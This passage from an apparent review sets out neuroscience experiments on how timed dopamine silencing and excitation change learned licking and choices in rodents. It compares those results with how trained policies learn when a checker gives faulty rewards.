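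In most of these experiments, the mouse gets the milk whether or not it licks. This is Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that a cue predicts a reward. Language models and agents train in a way that is closer to instrumental learning, in which an animal must do something to earn the reward, such as press a lever. However, most of the detailed evidence on timing comes from Pavlovian tasks.

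### Dopamine and the prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that some neurons release to influence others. The dopamine neurons in these experiments lie in two neighbouring parts of the midbrain, the ventral tegmental area (VTA) and the substantia nigra pars compacta (SNc). Many of them release dopamine in the striatum. There it changes the strength of connections from the cortex, according to *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* (2024).

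The case that dopamine works as a teaching signal began with recordings of dopamine neurons. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (Schultz, 2024) reviews the main findings. These neurons fire a short burst when a reward is better than predicted, pause when it is worse, and don't respond when it is as predicted. The same reward can therefore excite them when the animal expected a smaller one and inhibit them when it expected a larger one. If a reward is late, firing drops at the moment the animal expected it and rises when it arrives.

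A critic's prediction error during training has the same properties. If a trained mouse fully expects milk worth 1 after an odour it cannot predict, the undiscounted error is $+1$ at the odour, 0 when the milk arrives and $-1$ if the milk does not arrive. The review *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (2017) describes the matching change in the brain. Dopamine neurons respond to the reward early in training, but with repeated pairings this response shrinks and a response to the cue appears.

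Not all recordings follow this pattern. In *Opposite initialization to novel cues in dopamine signaling in ventral and posterior striatum in mice* (2017), the dopamine response to predicted water in the ventral striatum of ten mice shrank over a week of training, but no clear response to the odour developed. In the posterior striatum, new odours evoked strong responses from the first day, and the response to water stayed about the same. Schultz also lists slower dopamine changes that accompany movement, arousal and risk, so dopamine can do more than signal prediction errors even where its brief response to reward resembles one.

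The evidence that the dopamine signal causes learning comes from changing it artificially, because recordings can't show causation. Schultz describes rodents and monkeys that repeat actions which excite their dopamine neurons, and rodents that avoid places where researchers inhibit them. Artificial excitation also makes dopamine neurons respond to the cue that precedes it. If the excitation then doesn't come, the neurons pause when it was due, as they do when a natural reward is missing.

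### Changing the signal with light

Optogenetics can change the activity of chosen neurons for a second or less. A virus carries the gene for a light-sensitive protein into the neurons, and a thin optical fibre brings laser light to them. The protein eNpHR3.0 reduces firing while the light is on, and Chrimson increases it. Control animals usually have the same surgery and receive the same light, but their neurons make only a fluorescent protein. If the controls behave normally, heat from the laser or damage from the fibre can't explain the result.

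In *Dopamine neurons create Pavlovian conditioned stimuli with circuit-defined motivational properties*, Saunders, Richard and colleagues (2018) replaced natural rewards with brief excitation of dopamine neurons. Cues that preceded the excitation came to influence behaviour much as cues for food do.

A stricter test uses blocking. If a rat already knows that a light predicts a food pellet, it usually learns little about a sound added to the light, because the pellet is no surprise. Exciting dopamine neurons as the pellet arrives should restore the surprise, so that the rat learns about the sound. *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons depend on stimulation frequency* (2024) used one second of excitation in this way and cites earlier experiments in which such excitation produced learning.

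Blocking experiments test what an animal learns about a new cue. A trained policy facing a faulty checker already has a useful response to the cue and could lose it, so silencing dopamine neurons in trained animals is a closer match.

### Silencing dopamine before or after the milk

Dopamine neurons respond to rewards but are also active around movements, so a mouse that licks less after researchers silence these neurons with a laser may have learned something or may find it harder to move. Lee, Claar and colleagues (2020) separated these possibilities in *Temporally restricted dopaminergic control of reward-conditioned movements* by changing when they turned the laser on.

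Each trial began with one second of odour. Two seconds after the odour ended, a spout delivered 5 microlitres of sweetened milk to a hungry mouse whose head was held still by a metal bar. The mice trained for three to five days at 100 trials a day, after which they typically started licking before the milk arrived on more than 85% of trials. A test session had three blocks of 40 trials, with the laser on only in the second block.

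In one session the laser silenced neurons in and around the VTA for two seconds from the moment the milk arrived. Anticipatory licking, which starts between the odour and the milk, became significantly less likely than in the controls. The decline took about ten trials. Because the laser came on only after the period for anticipatory licking had ended, it could affect this licking only on later trials, just as a false mark can affect only later episodes.

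In another session with the same mice, the laser came on one second before the odour and went off when the milk arrived, so it covered the whole period in which the mice started to lick. On average, the probability of licking hardly changed. If dopamine neurons directly drove the licking, silencing them should have reduced it sharply.

The table shows the results for all the periods and brain regions in which Lee and colleagues silenced neurons.

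| Region | Laser on | Mice | Anticipatory licking |
|---|---|---|---|
| VTA | For 2 seconds from the milk | 18, plus 14 controls | Fell |
| VTA | From 1 second before the odour until the milk | The same mice | No significant change |
| VTA | Both periods, 6 seconds in all | 9, plus 13 controls | Fell about as much as with silencing after the milk alone |
| VTA | For 2 seconds, starting 0.25 seconds after the milk | 10, plus 11 controls | Fell |
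| VTA | For 2 seconds, starting 0.5 or 1 second after the milk | The same mice | No significant difference from controls |
| Lateral SNc | Before the milk | 9 | Fell |
| Lateral SNc | After the milk | The same mice | Fell more |
| Secondary motor cortex | Before the milk | 9 | Fell |
| Secondary motor cortex | After the milk | The same mice | Smaller effect than before the milk |

### Why the timing mattered

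Lee and colleagues checked whether the laser silenced the neurons equally well before and after the milk, since weaker silencing beforehand could have explained the weaker effect. They recorded from 85 cells that were probably dopamine neurons, judging by their firing patterns. The laser reduced their firing by an average of 21% in both periods. This partial silencing was enough to disrupt later licking when it came after the milk, but it made no clear difference when it came before. Complete silencing before the milk might still have reduced licking.

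Neurons can also fire an extra burst when a laser switches off. In the session with silencing before the milk, the laser switched off just as the milk arrived, so a burst then might have hidden a harmful effect. The six-second laser addressed this problem by switching off two seconds after the milk arrived. It reduced licking no more than silencing after the milk alone did, so adding the earlier silencing made no measurable difference. This is also evidence against pulse length as the explanation.

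The motor cortex experiment showed that the procedure could detect a direct effect on movement in the period before the milk. The secondary motor cortex helps control licking, and silencing it had more effect before the milk than after, the reverse of the pattern in dopamine neurons.

The lateral SNc results only partly fit the common association of the VTA with reward and the SNc with movement. Silencing lateral SNc neurons before the milk reduced licking, which suggests a role in movement, but silencing them after the milk had a larger effect. The reward-time signal therefore had an influence in the lateral SNc as well as in the VTA.

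Experiments that delayed the laser narrowed the critical period. Licking fell significantly when silencing began with the milk or a quarter of a second later, and the effect shrank almost linearly as the delay grew. A general effect of silencing dopamine neurons once per trial wouldn't depend so closely on a fraction of a second. Lee and colleagues extrapolated to estimate that the effect would disappear at a delay of 1.6 seconds (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 2 seconds). That is longer than any delay they tested, and the estimate assumes the decline stays linear.

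The paper compares this window with an experiment on brain tissue, in which dopamine strengthened connections if it arrived 0.3 to 2 seconds after the input to a cell. However, the window in mice runs from the reward to the silencing, while the interval in the tissue experiment runs from a cell's input to the dopamine. In the mouse task, the odour had already been gone for two seconds when the milk came, so the brain must have kept some trace of it for the later signal to act on.

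### A smaller reward or a less motivated mouse?

If silencing makes the reward signal too low, its effects should resemble those of a real cut in the reward. Lee and colleagues tested this in seven other mice, which had neither the virus nor the fibres, by reducing the milk in the second block from 5 microlitres to 3 in one session and to 2 in another. Anticipatory licking fell, more so with 2 microlitres than with 3, and recovered when the full amount returned.

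The resemblance supports the idea that silencing lowers the value the mouse assigns to the milk, but a general loss of motivation would also reduce licking. To separate these explanations, Lee and colleagues trained eight more mice on two odours that predicted the same milk. The odours came in random order, and the laser silenced VTA neurons after the milk on trials with one odour but not the other. Licking fell significantly more for the odour paired with silencing. A general loss of motivation should have reduced licking equally for both odours, since the mouse encountered both in the same session and state.

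Licking for the other odour also fell, but by less. Lee and colleagues suggest that the mice generalized from one odour to the other. Fullness or fatigue late in the session might also have contributed, and the experiment cannot rule this out because it had no final block without the laser and no group without the light-sensitive protein. Fullness or fatigue would not explain the difference between the two odours.

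Another possibility is that silencing made the mice drink less, so that they really did receive a smaller reward. van Zessen, Phillips and colleagues (2012) make this plausible in *Activation of VTA GABA neurons disrupts reward consumption*. They excited neighbouring cells that directly inhibit dopamine neurons by releasing the chemical GABA. This disrupted reward consumption but left anticipatory behaviour intact. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the mice drank on about as many trials with the laser on as with it off, but licked less while drinking. The effect on anticipatory licking was significantly larger, though reduced drinking might still explain part of the decline.

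Lee and colleagues removed the milk altogether and, at the time it was due, used two seconds of light to excite VTA neurons in ten mice with Chrimson. Eight controls received the same light, which did not excite their neurons, and they soon stopped licking in response to the odour. The mice with Chrimson mostly kept licking. Ten short pulses over about half a second had a similar effect in four further mice. A reward signal could therefore keep a learned response going without a reward, and reduced drinking can't explain this because there was no milk. This is the closest match in the experiment to a false pass.

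Silencing and excitation changed the early response in opposite directions. The commentary *When does midbrain dopamine activity exert its effects on behavior?* (Coddington, 2020) describes dopamine's influence on behavior as indirect, through learning mechanisms confined to a brief period after the reward.

It is less certain whether the disturbed signal was a prediction error in the strict sense. Calcium rises when neurons are active, and light measurements in six trained mice showed it rising after both the odour and the milk, more steeply after the milk. If the neurons signalled only prediction errors, their response to fully expected milk should have been small. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test explicitly for prediction errors, so the neurons may have carried other information too.

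The experiment is also limited because the mice were all male, the researchers knew which condition each animal was in, and licking by a mouse that can't move its head may not represent freely chosen behaviour.

### Effects that outlast the laser

Lee and colleagues followed the decline in licking over tens of trials. In *Cue and reward evoked dopamine activity is necessary for maintaining learned Pavlovian associations*, van Zessen, Flores-Dourojeanni and colleagues (2021) also trained mice until a cue reliably produced anticipatory licking, then silenced VTA dopamine neurons as the reward arrived. The learned behaviour broke down even though the rewards continued. The effect grew over trials and was still present on the next training day.

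The effect was still present the next day, which is good evidence of learning, because a temporary loss of movement or appetite should have ended soon after the laser was turned off. The mice also moved normally and licked normally outside the task, so they hadn't lost the ability to lick.

These mice had already learned the task and still received correct rewards throughout, but their past training didn't protect the response from a disturbed signal. Past training also doesn't protect a policy that learned from an accurate checker and then continues training with a faulty one.

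Lee and colleagues left open whether their result would apply to instrumental behaviour. Fischbach-Weiss and Janak (2019), in *Decreases in Cued Reward Seeking After Reward-Paired Inhibition of Mesolimbic Dopamine*, provide evidence that it can. They paired inhibition of dopamine neurons with reward in three lever-pressing procedures. The animals' reward seeking in response to cues decreased at times when there was no inhibition, and only for the association that had been paired with inhibition.

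This extends the evidence from licking for free milk to actions that animals perform to obtain a reward. The change appeared when the neurons were free to fire normally, so a direct effect of inhibition on pressing can't explain it. Its specificity argues against a general loss of motivation, as the two-odour experiment does for licking. The result shows a change in how much animals respond to a cue for reward, but it doesn't establish that a disturbed signal would make an animal switch from a better early action to a worse one. Systematic reward errors can cause such a switch in a trained policy.

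### Silencing dopamine while the cue is present

In experiments that use a laser to silence dopamine neurons during the cue, the laser is on while the animal responds, so it can change the response directly, without any learning. A direct effect should appear on the first trial with the laser and disappear on the first trial without it. An effect that works through learning should leave the response on the first laser trial unchanged and carry over to trials when the laser is off.

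van Zessen and colleagues found that inhibiting the dopamine response to the cue also robustly decreased learned licking. They conclude that this response strongly drives learned behaviour. Lee and colleagues' VTA results point the other way, since silencing before the milk had no significant effect there. One possible reason is that their laser left about four fifths of the firing intact, which may have been enough for the mice to respond normally. Their task also left a gap between the end of the odour and the milk.

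The lateral SNc experiment shows how to tell an effect on performance from an effect on learning. Silencing before the milk throughout a block had reduced licking, but the decline might have built up through learning from trial to trial. Lee and colleagues therefore switched the laser on during a random half of 100 trials. The mice licked less often on the laser trials, by about as much as in the block design. A learning deficit would have carried over to the trials without the laser, so this difference reflects a direct effect on performance.

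Another way to limit learning is to withhold rewards during the test. In *Mesolimbic dopamine projections mediate cue-motivated reward seeking but not reward retrieval in rats*, Halbout, Marshall and colleagues (2019) did this with rats that had separately learned that a particular sound preceded food pellets and that pressing a lever sometimes produced them. After a period of unrewarded pressing, the researchers played the sound with the lever available and delivered no food. Normally the sound made the rats press more.

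Halbout and colleagues used a virus to add an artificial receptor to the VTA dopamine neurons of 18 rats, then silenced those neurons with a drug that acts on the receptor. The drug removed the extra pressing in these rats but didn't significantly reduce it in 14 rats without the receptor. It had no specific effect on how often the sound led the rats to check the food cup after a press. Injecting the drug into the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, also weakened the extra pressing in seven rats, but injecting it into the medial prefrontal cortex of nine others did not.

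No food arrived during these tests, so the drug couldn't have distorted the signal that follows a reward. The result therefore mainly concerns performance. But a rat can learn from a missing pellet that the sound no longer predicts food, so the design doesn't rule out an effect on learning. The drug also acts for much longer than a laser pulse. It reduced dopamine activity throughout the test, including between sounds, so the experiment doesn't show that the brief response to the cue caused the change.

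Dopamine at the cue may also contribute to learning, so the effect of silencing can't be inferred from its timing alone. Morrens, Aydın and Janse van Rensburg (2020), in *Cue-Evoked Dopamine Promotes Conditioned Responding during Learning*, recorded dopamine responses to new and familiar stimuli and concluded that the dopamine response to a cue, as well as the prediction error at the reward, promotes learned responses. Silencing dopamine at the cue could therefore slow learning in an untrained animal and suppress an established response in a trained one. Distinguishing these two effects requires trials without the laser, even when the laser never overlaps with the reward.

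## Explaining the animal results and comparing them with trained policies

When Lee and colleagues silenced dopamine neurons as the milk arrived, mice came to lick less in response to the odour, much as other mice did when they received less milk. Temporal-difference learning explains this similarity. Other theories explain parts of the animal evidence differently, which affects how far the results apply to trained policies.

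### A smaller prediction error or a smaller reward

Suppose silencing subtracts a fixed amount $b$ from the prediction error when the reward arrives. Moving $b$ next to the reward gives

$$\big[r + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s)\big] - b = (r - b) + \gamma \hat V(s') - \hat V(s).$$

The right-hand side is the prediction error for a reward of $r - b$. The learner updates its values only from the error, so it learns the same thing from a full reward with a disturbed signal as from a smaller reward with a normal signal.

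For example, let the odour's value start at 1 and let silencing subtract 0.4, so that the value's new target is 0.6. With a learning rate of 0.2, the first trial lowers the value to $1 + 0.2 \times (0.6 - 1) = 0.92$ and the second lowers it to 0.856. After $n$ trials it is

$$V_n = 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.8^n,$$

which gives about 0.64 after 10 trials. If the laser then stays off, the value climbs back to about 0.96 over the next 10.

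This example is illustrative and was not fitted to the mouse data. The numbers are arbitrary, value is not the same as licking, and the calculation omits the delay between odour and milk. But if value is proportional to volume, cutting the milk from 5 microlitres to 3, as Lee and colleagues did, would also set a target of 0.6.

The equivalence holds only if silencing subtracts from the error. If silencing only multiplied the error by a fraction, it would have no effect on a fully expected reward, whose error is already zero. Real silencing probably does some of both. Dopamine neurons fire at a background rate when nothing surprising happens, so a laser that removes a fifth of all their firing lowers the signal below that rate even if the milk is fully expected.

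The equation also doesn't establish that dopamine works like reward in the brain. In *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*, Sharpe, Batchelor and colleagues (2020) tested this in rats with a blocking design. The rats first learned that cue A came before sound X. The researchers then presented a second cue, C, together with A before X. Exciting dopamine neurons for one second at the start of X overcame the blocking. After the researchers paired X with food, the rats went to the food port more often when they heard C than when they heard a control cue.

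However, the rats pressed a lever no more for C than for the control cue, though they pressed more for X. The dopamine burst had apparently linked C to X without making C valuable. A second experiment with more bursts also found no added value. So extra dopamine doesn't always have the same effect as extra reward. These experiments excited neurons between neutral cues, though, and didn't test silencing them at the time of a reward.

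### Separating learning from movement

In a March 2026 preprint, *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, Hennig, Burrell and colleagues simulated inhibition of dopamine neurons at the cue or at the reward. They trained a temporal-difference learner on 500 normal trials, then subtracted 0.1 from its prediction error at one of those two times. They compared two rules for licking. Under the first, licking depends on the cue's learned value, so dopamine can affect it only through learning. Under the second, licking depends on the prediction error at the cue, so dopamine can also affect it immediately.

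With inhibition on consecutive trials, both rules reproduced the pattern Hennig and colleagues took from the experiments by Lee and van Zessen. Inhibition at either time reduced licking, and inhibition at the reward reduced it more. A block of such trials can't separate learning from a direct effect on movement, because inhibition on one trial changes the value the animal starts the next one with.

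Inhibition on random trials avoids this problem because the learned value is the same on trials with and without inhibition. In the simulations, random inhibition at the cue made no difference under the value rule but reduced licking on the inhibited trials under the prediction-error rule.

The random design can't reveal learning in the same way when the laser comes on at the reward. With the numbers above, silencing after a random half of trials would give an average target of 0.8. Licking would then fall by about the same amount on trials with and without the laser, because it happens before the laser comes on.

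Hennig and colleagues consider Lee and colleagues' random-trial experiment strong evidence that dopamine affects licking directly. But that result came from the lateral SNc, not the VTA, so the direct effect may not apply to all dopamine neurons.

Hennig and colleagues also reanalysed recordings from earlier studies. In 14 mice on the last day of training, the dopamine response to an odour and the amount of licking on the same trial had an average correlation of 0.33. Licking also increased just after spontaneous dopamine peaks between trials, though not in a later phase in which a second odour signalled extra rewards.

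These correlations are weaker evidence than the random-trial experiment. A simulated learner whose licking depended only on value showed a similar but smaller correlation when its perception of the odour was noisy. Changes in arousal could also affect both dopamine and licking.

### Learning backward from the reward

In a rival account, animals don't learn mainly by predicting what follows a cue. When a reward arrives, they look back at what came before it and learn how often the cue precedes the reward. Bayes' rule then turns this backward association into a prediction:

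$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{cue}) = P(\text{cue} \mid \text{reward}) \times \frac{P(\text{reward})}{P(\text{cue})}.$$

This retrospective theory is called ANCCR (adjusted net contingency for causal relations). Its supporters propose that dopamine controls how much an animal learns when it looks back at earlier events.

Burke, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Duration between rewards controls the rate of behavioral and dopaminergic learning*, tested one of its predictions by changing the time between rewards. Thirsty mice heard a short tone and then received sugar water. They needed about 176, 94, 17 and 9 pairings to learn when trials were 30, 60, 300 and 600 seconds apart. Total training time was roughly an hour and a half in each case, so learning per reward grew in proportion to the time between rewards.

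The theory predicts this because animals update the backward association only when a reward arrives, so rarer updates have to be larger to cover the same stretch of past experience. Another test separated the spacing of rewards from the spacing of tones. When only half the tones led to a reward, the rewards were twice as far apart and the mice needed about 45 of them instead of 94. The rule did not hold at 3,600 seconds, where the mice needed 3.6 pairings instead of the predicted 1.3.

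A standard temporal-difference model doesn't explain this proportional relationship, and it fitted the data much worse than ANCCR. When Burke and colleagues scaled that model's learning rate by the time between rewards, its fit came much closer to ANCCR's (352.7 against 347.2, where lower is better). They object that nothing in temporal-difference theory justifies the scaling, and the adjusted model still needed more total training time when trials were further apart. The results are therefore clearer evidence against a fixed learning rate than against prediction errors in general.

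In a January 2026 preprint, *Memory erasure by dopamine-gated retrospective learning*, Jeong, Zsembik and colleagues examined what remains after a learned response disappears. Mice learned that two tones, A and B, each led to sugar water half the time. If each tone plays 20 times, 10 of the 20 rewards follow A, so $P(A \mid \text{reward}) = 0.5$. There are as many rewards as A tones, so the predicted chance of a reward after A is also 0.5.

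If all rewards stop, that prediction falls to zero, but the backward association stays at 0.5 because no reward arrives to update it. If B continues to earn rewards while A doesn't, every reward arrives without A and weakens A's association. The theory therefore predicts that mice will relearn A quickly if all rewards stopped and slowly if B continued to earn them.

The results matched this prediction. Mice that had stopped receiving any rewards relearned A within a few trials. Mice that had kept receiving rewards after B took about as long to relearn A as they had taken to learn it originally, and 40% never relearned it. The same selective loss appeared when the rewarded B trials came in separate sessions, after the response to A had already disappeared. Theories in which the animal stores a separate memory for each inferred context predict that the memory of A would survive in that case.

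Jeong and colleagues then silenced dopamine neurons for five seconds, starting at each reward that followed B. These mice later relearned A faster than controls did. Disturbing the reward signal had apparently protected an old association that normal rewards would have erased.

During the silencing, responses to both tones fell. Jeong and colleagues interpret this as a lower estimate of the reward's size, with the link between tone and reward intact. The prediction-error account also predicts weaker responses, but explains them by a change in the tone's learned value. A decline in licking while the reward signal is disturbed therefore can't distinguish the two accounts, though the speed of recovery may be more informative.

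The main evidence for the prediction-error account comes from a 2025 study by Qian and colleagues, which Hennig and Jeong both discuss. The chance of reward after one odour stayed the same throughout. Adding unannounced rewards between trials reduced licking to that odour, but adding rewards announced by a second odour did not have the same effect. A simple backward count predicts the same drop in licking in both cases, because neither kind of added reward follows the first odour.

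Prediction errors explain the difference. Rewards that arrive without a cue raise the value of the background, so the first odour signals a smaller improvement over what the mouse already expected. When a second odour precedes the extra rewards, the mouse learns to predict them from that odour, and the background value rises less.

Jeong and colleagues reply that the mice may have treated the two odours as partly the same, in which case every signalled reward still followed a familiar kind of cue. Their model fits the results with this assumption added, but they acknowledge that neither theory naturally includes it. On the spacing of rewards, Hennig and colleagues point out that learning speed is known to depend on the contrast between reward expected during a cue and reward expected between cues. Prediction errors involve this kind of contrast, but Hennig and colleagues haven't used it to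 derive the proportional rule that Burke and colleagues found.

### Rewards as information

An animal can also use a reward to infer which situation it is in, and this can change its later choices. *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference* (Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton, 2024) studied this with a two-step task. A mouse chose left or right, and each choice led to its usual port, upper or lower, 80% of the time. In most periods, one port gave water on 80% of visits and the other on 20%, and the better port changed from time to time.

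After a reward, the mice tended to make the choice that usually led to the rewarded port, even when a different choice had taken them there by chance. Repeating the rewarded choice would not have produced this pattern. Their dopamine signals resembled prediction errors and were largest at the outcome.

The researchers then excited VTA dopamine neurons on a quarter of trials in seven mice. Excitation just after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat that choice on the next trial. Excitation at the outcome had no detectable effect on the next choice, although the mice started the next trial sooner. Silencing the neurons in seven other mice didn't change their choices either. For manipulations at the outcome, the data favoured no effect by factors of about 21 for excitation and 16 for silencing.

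The silencing did affect behavior in a simpler task, where mice chose between two ports that each gave a reward half the time. When silencing accompanied the outcome at one port, the mice became less likely to choose that port. In this task, the outcome came soon after the choice, with no second action in between.

Blanco-Pozo and colleagues explain the two-step result by inference about a hidden state, in this case which port currently pays more. Leaving aside periods when both ports pay equally, a mouse with no initial preference should think the upper port is the better one with probability

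$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.8$$

after one reward there, and about 0.94 after two in a row. The water and the sound that announces it carry this information whatever the dopamine neurons do.

A neural network reproduced the behaviour. One part, representing the frontal cortex, learned to predict the next observation. Another, representing the basal ganglia, learned values and actions from prediction errors. After training, the researchers held the network's weights fixed. Its choices still followed the better port because activity in the first part carried information about past outcomes from trial to trial.

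They then simulated a dopamine burst as a single change to the weights in the second part. A burst after the first choice strengthened that choice. A burst at the outcome strengthened only the last action, entering the port, and did not affect the choice between left and right. The second result depends on the learning rule as well as on inference, because with a long eligibility trace the burst would also strengthen the first choice somewhat.

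The result doesn't necessarily conflict with the decline in licking that Lee and colleagues found. They silenced neurons on 40 trials in a row. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues left at least two normal trials after each manipulated one and tested the effect on the next choice, so they could have missed slow learning from dopamine at the outcome. The mice in the two-step task also had a reason to track a hidden state, while mice in a task with one odour and regular milk had no such reason.

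### Delayed outcomes in people

People can also use knowledge of a task to decide which earlier choice deserves credit. In *Neural mechanisms of credit assignment for delayed outcomes during contingent learning*, Witkowski, Rondot and colleagues (2025) scanned the brains of 20 people as they chose between two shapes. Each shape led to one of two gift cards, with probabilities that changed over time. In one condition, participants saw the result of a choice after a few seconds. In the other, they had to make another choice before seeing the result.

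Participants' later choices showed that they usually credited the correct shape in both conditions, but less precisely when they made another choice before seeing the result. In the simpler condition, activity in the lateral orbitofrontal cortex and the hippocampus identified the responsible shape when the result appeared. In the harder condition, the lateral frontal pole carried information about the choice whose result was still to come. The clearer this information was, the more clearly the other two regions represented that choice when its result appeared.

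Participants knew the structure of the task, so the study doesn't show how people would discover which choice mattered. It also included no false outcomes. Assigning credit precisely would not protect against these, since a person shown the wrong gift card would link it to the correct shape and draw a false conclusion about that shape.

### Animals and trained policies

Some parallels between these experiments and trained policies follow from equations that apply to both, while others are only analogies.

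| Point of comparison | Animal experiments | Trained policies | Basis of the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is distorted | The brain's response to a reward that still arrives | The reward itself, which is a number | Shared mathematics, if the animal learns from temporal-difference errors |
| How credit travels | Through a lasting trace of the cue, a look back from the reward, or knowledge of the task | Through the return, the critic, or one advantage for the whole response | Shared mathematics where the learning rules match; otherwise an analogy |
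| Whether learning continues | The animals can learn throughout | The weights change only during training | Shared mathematics: without an update, a wrong reward can't change the weights |
| Other evidence of the outcome | The animal can still taste the reward or hear its signal | Often none apart from the mark | Analogy |
| Adaptation without weight changes | Brain activity can carry past outcomes forward | A policy can adapt if it has access to past outcomes | Shared mathematics at a general level: both map a history to an action; the mechanisms may differ |

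Even if mice learn by temporal differences, their anticipatory licking for free milk is closer to a critic's prediction than to a policy's choice between actions. A laser that subtracts the same amount on every trial lowers the odour's value and therefore reduces licking, but a constant offset doesn't change a policy's choice between two paths.

The simple two-port task of Blanco-Pozo and colleagues is a better match for errors that favour one path, because silencing followed one choice and the mice learned to avoid that choice. But both ports were equally rewarded, so the experiment showed that a disturbed signal can shift a preference, but not that it can make an animal abandon a better option for a worse one.

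The retrospective account has a partial counterpart in policy-gradient learning. Suppose the reward is pass or fail, and the policy has an adjustable score for each possible first action and turns these scores into probabilities with the usual softmax function. The expected gradient for action $a$'s score is then

$$P(\text{pass})\,\big[P(a \mid \text{pass}) - \pi(a)\big].$$

An action therefore becomes more likely if it is more common among passed episodes than among all episodes. In the invented task with the path-dependent checker, the careful path makes up 50% of episodes but only 48.5% of passes, so training makes it less likely. With accurate marks, it would make up 66.7% of passes.

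Both theories use the probability of an earlier event given a later success, but a policy-gradient method doesn't store that probability as a separate memory or increase its learning rate when rewards are far apart. The animal results on spacing and memory erasure therefore give no reason to expect the same effects in a trained policy.

Other evidence about the outcome protects an early action only if the learner uses that evidence to choose. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the mice still drank the milk, but their anticipatory licking declined. In the two-step task, the mice could rely on the water and the sound, and disturbing dopamine didn't change their next choice. Similarly, a trusted grader's verdict can't help a language model during training unless it affects the update or the model can read it.

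The network with fixed weights resembles a language-model agent that reads its past results and changes its approach without further training. But for such an agent, a false mark is a false observation, which is different from a disturbed dopamine signal. If a random 20% of outcome reports in the two-step task were wrong and the learner knew this, one reported reward would raise its belief that the upper port is the better one from 0.5 to 0.68. A learner that trusted every report would raise it to 0.8. Blanco-Pozo and colleagues changed the dopamine signal but never misreported the outcome, so their results don't show how well inference works when marks are false.
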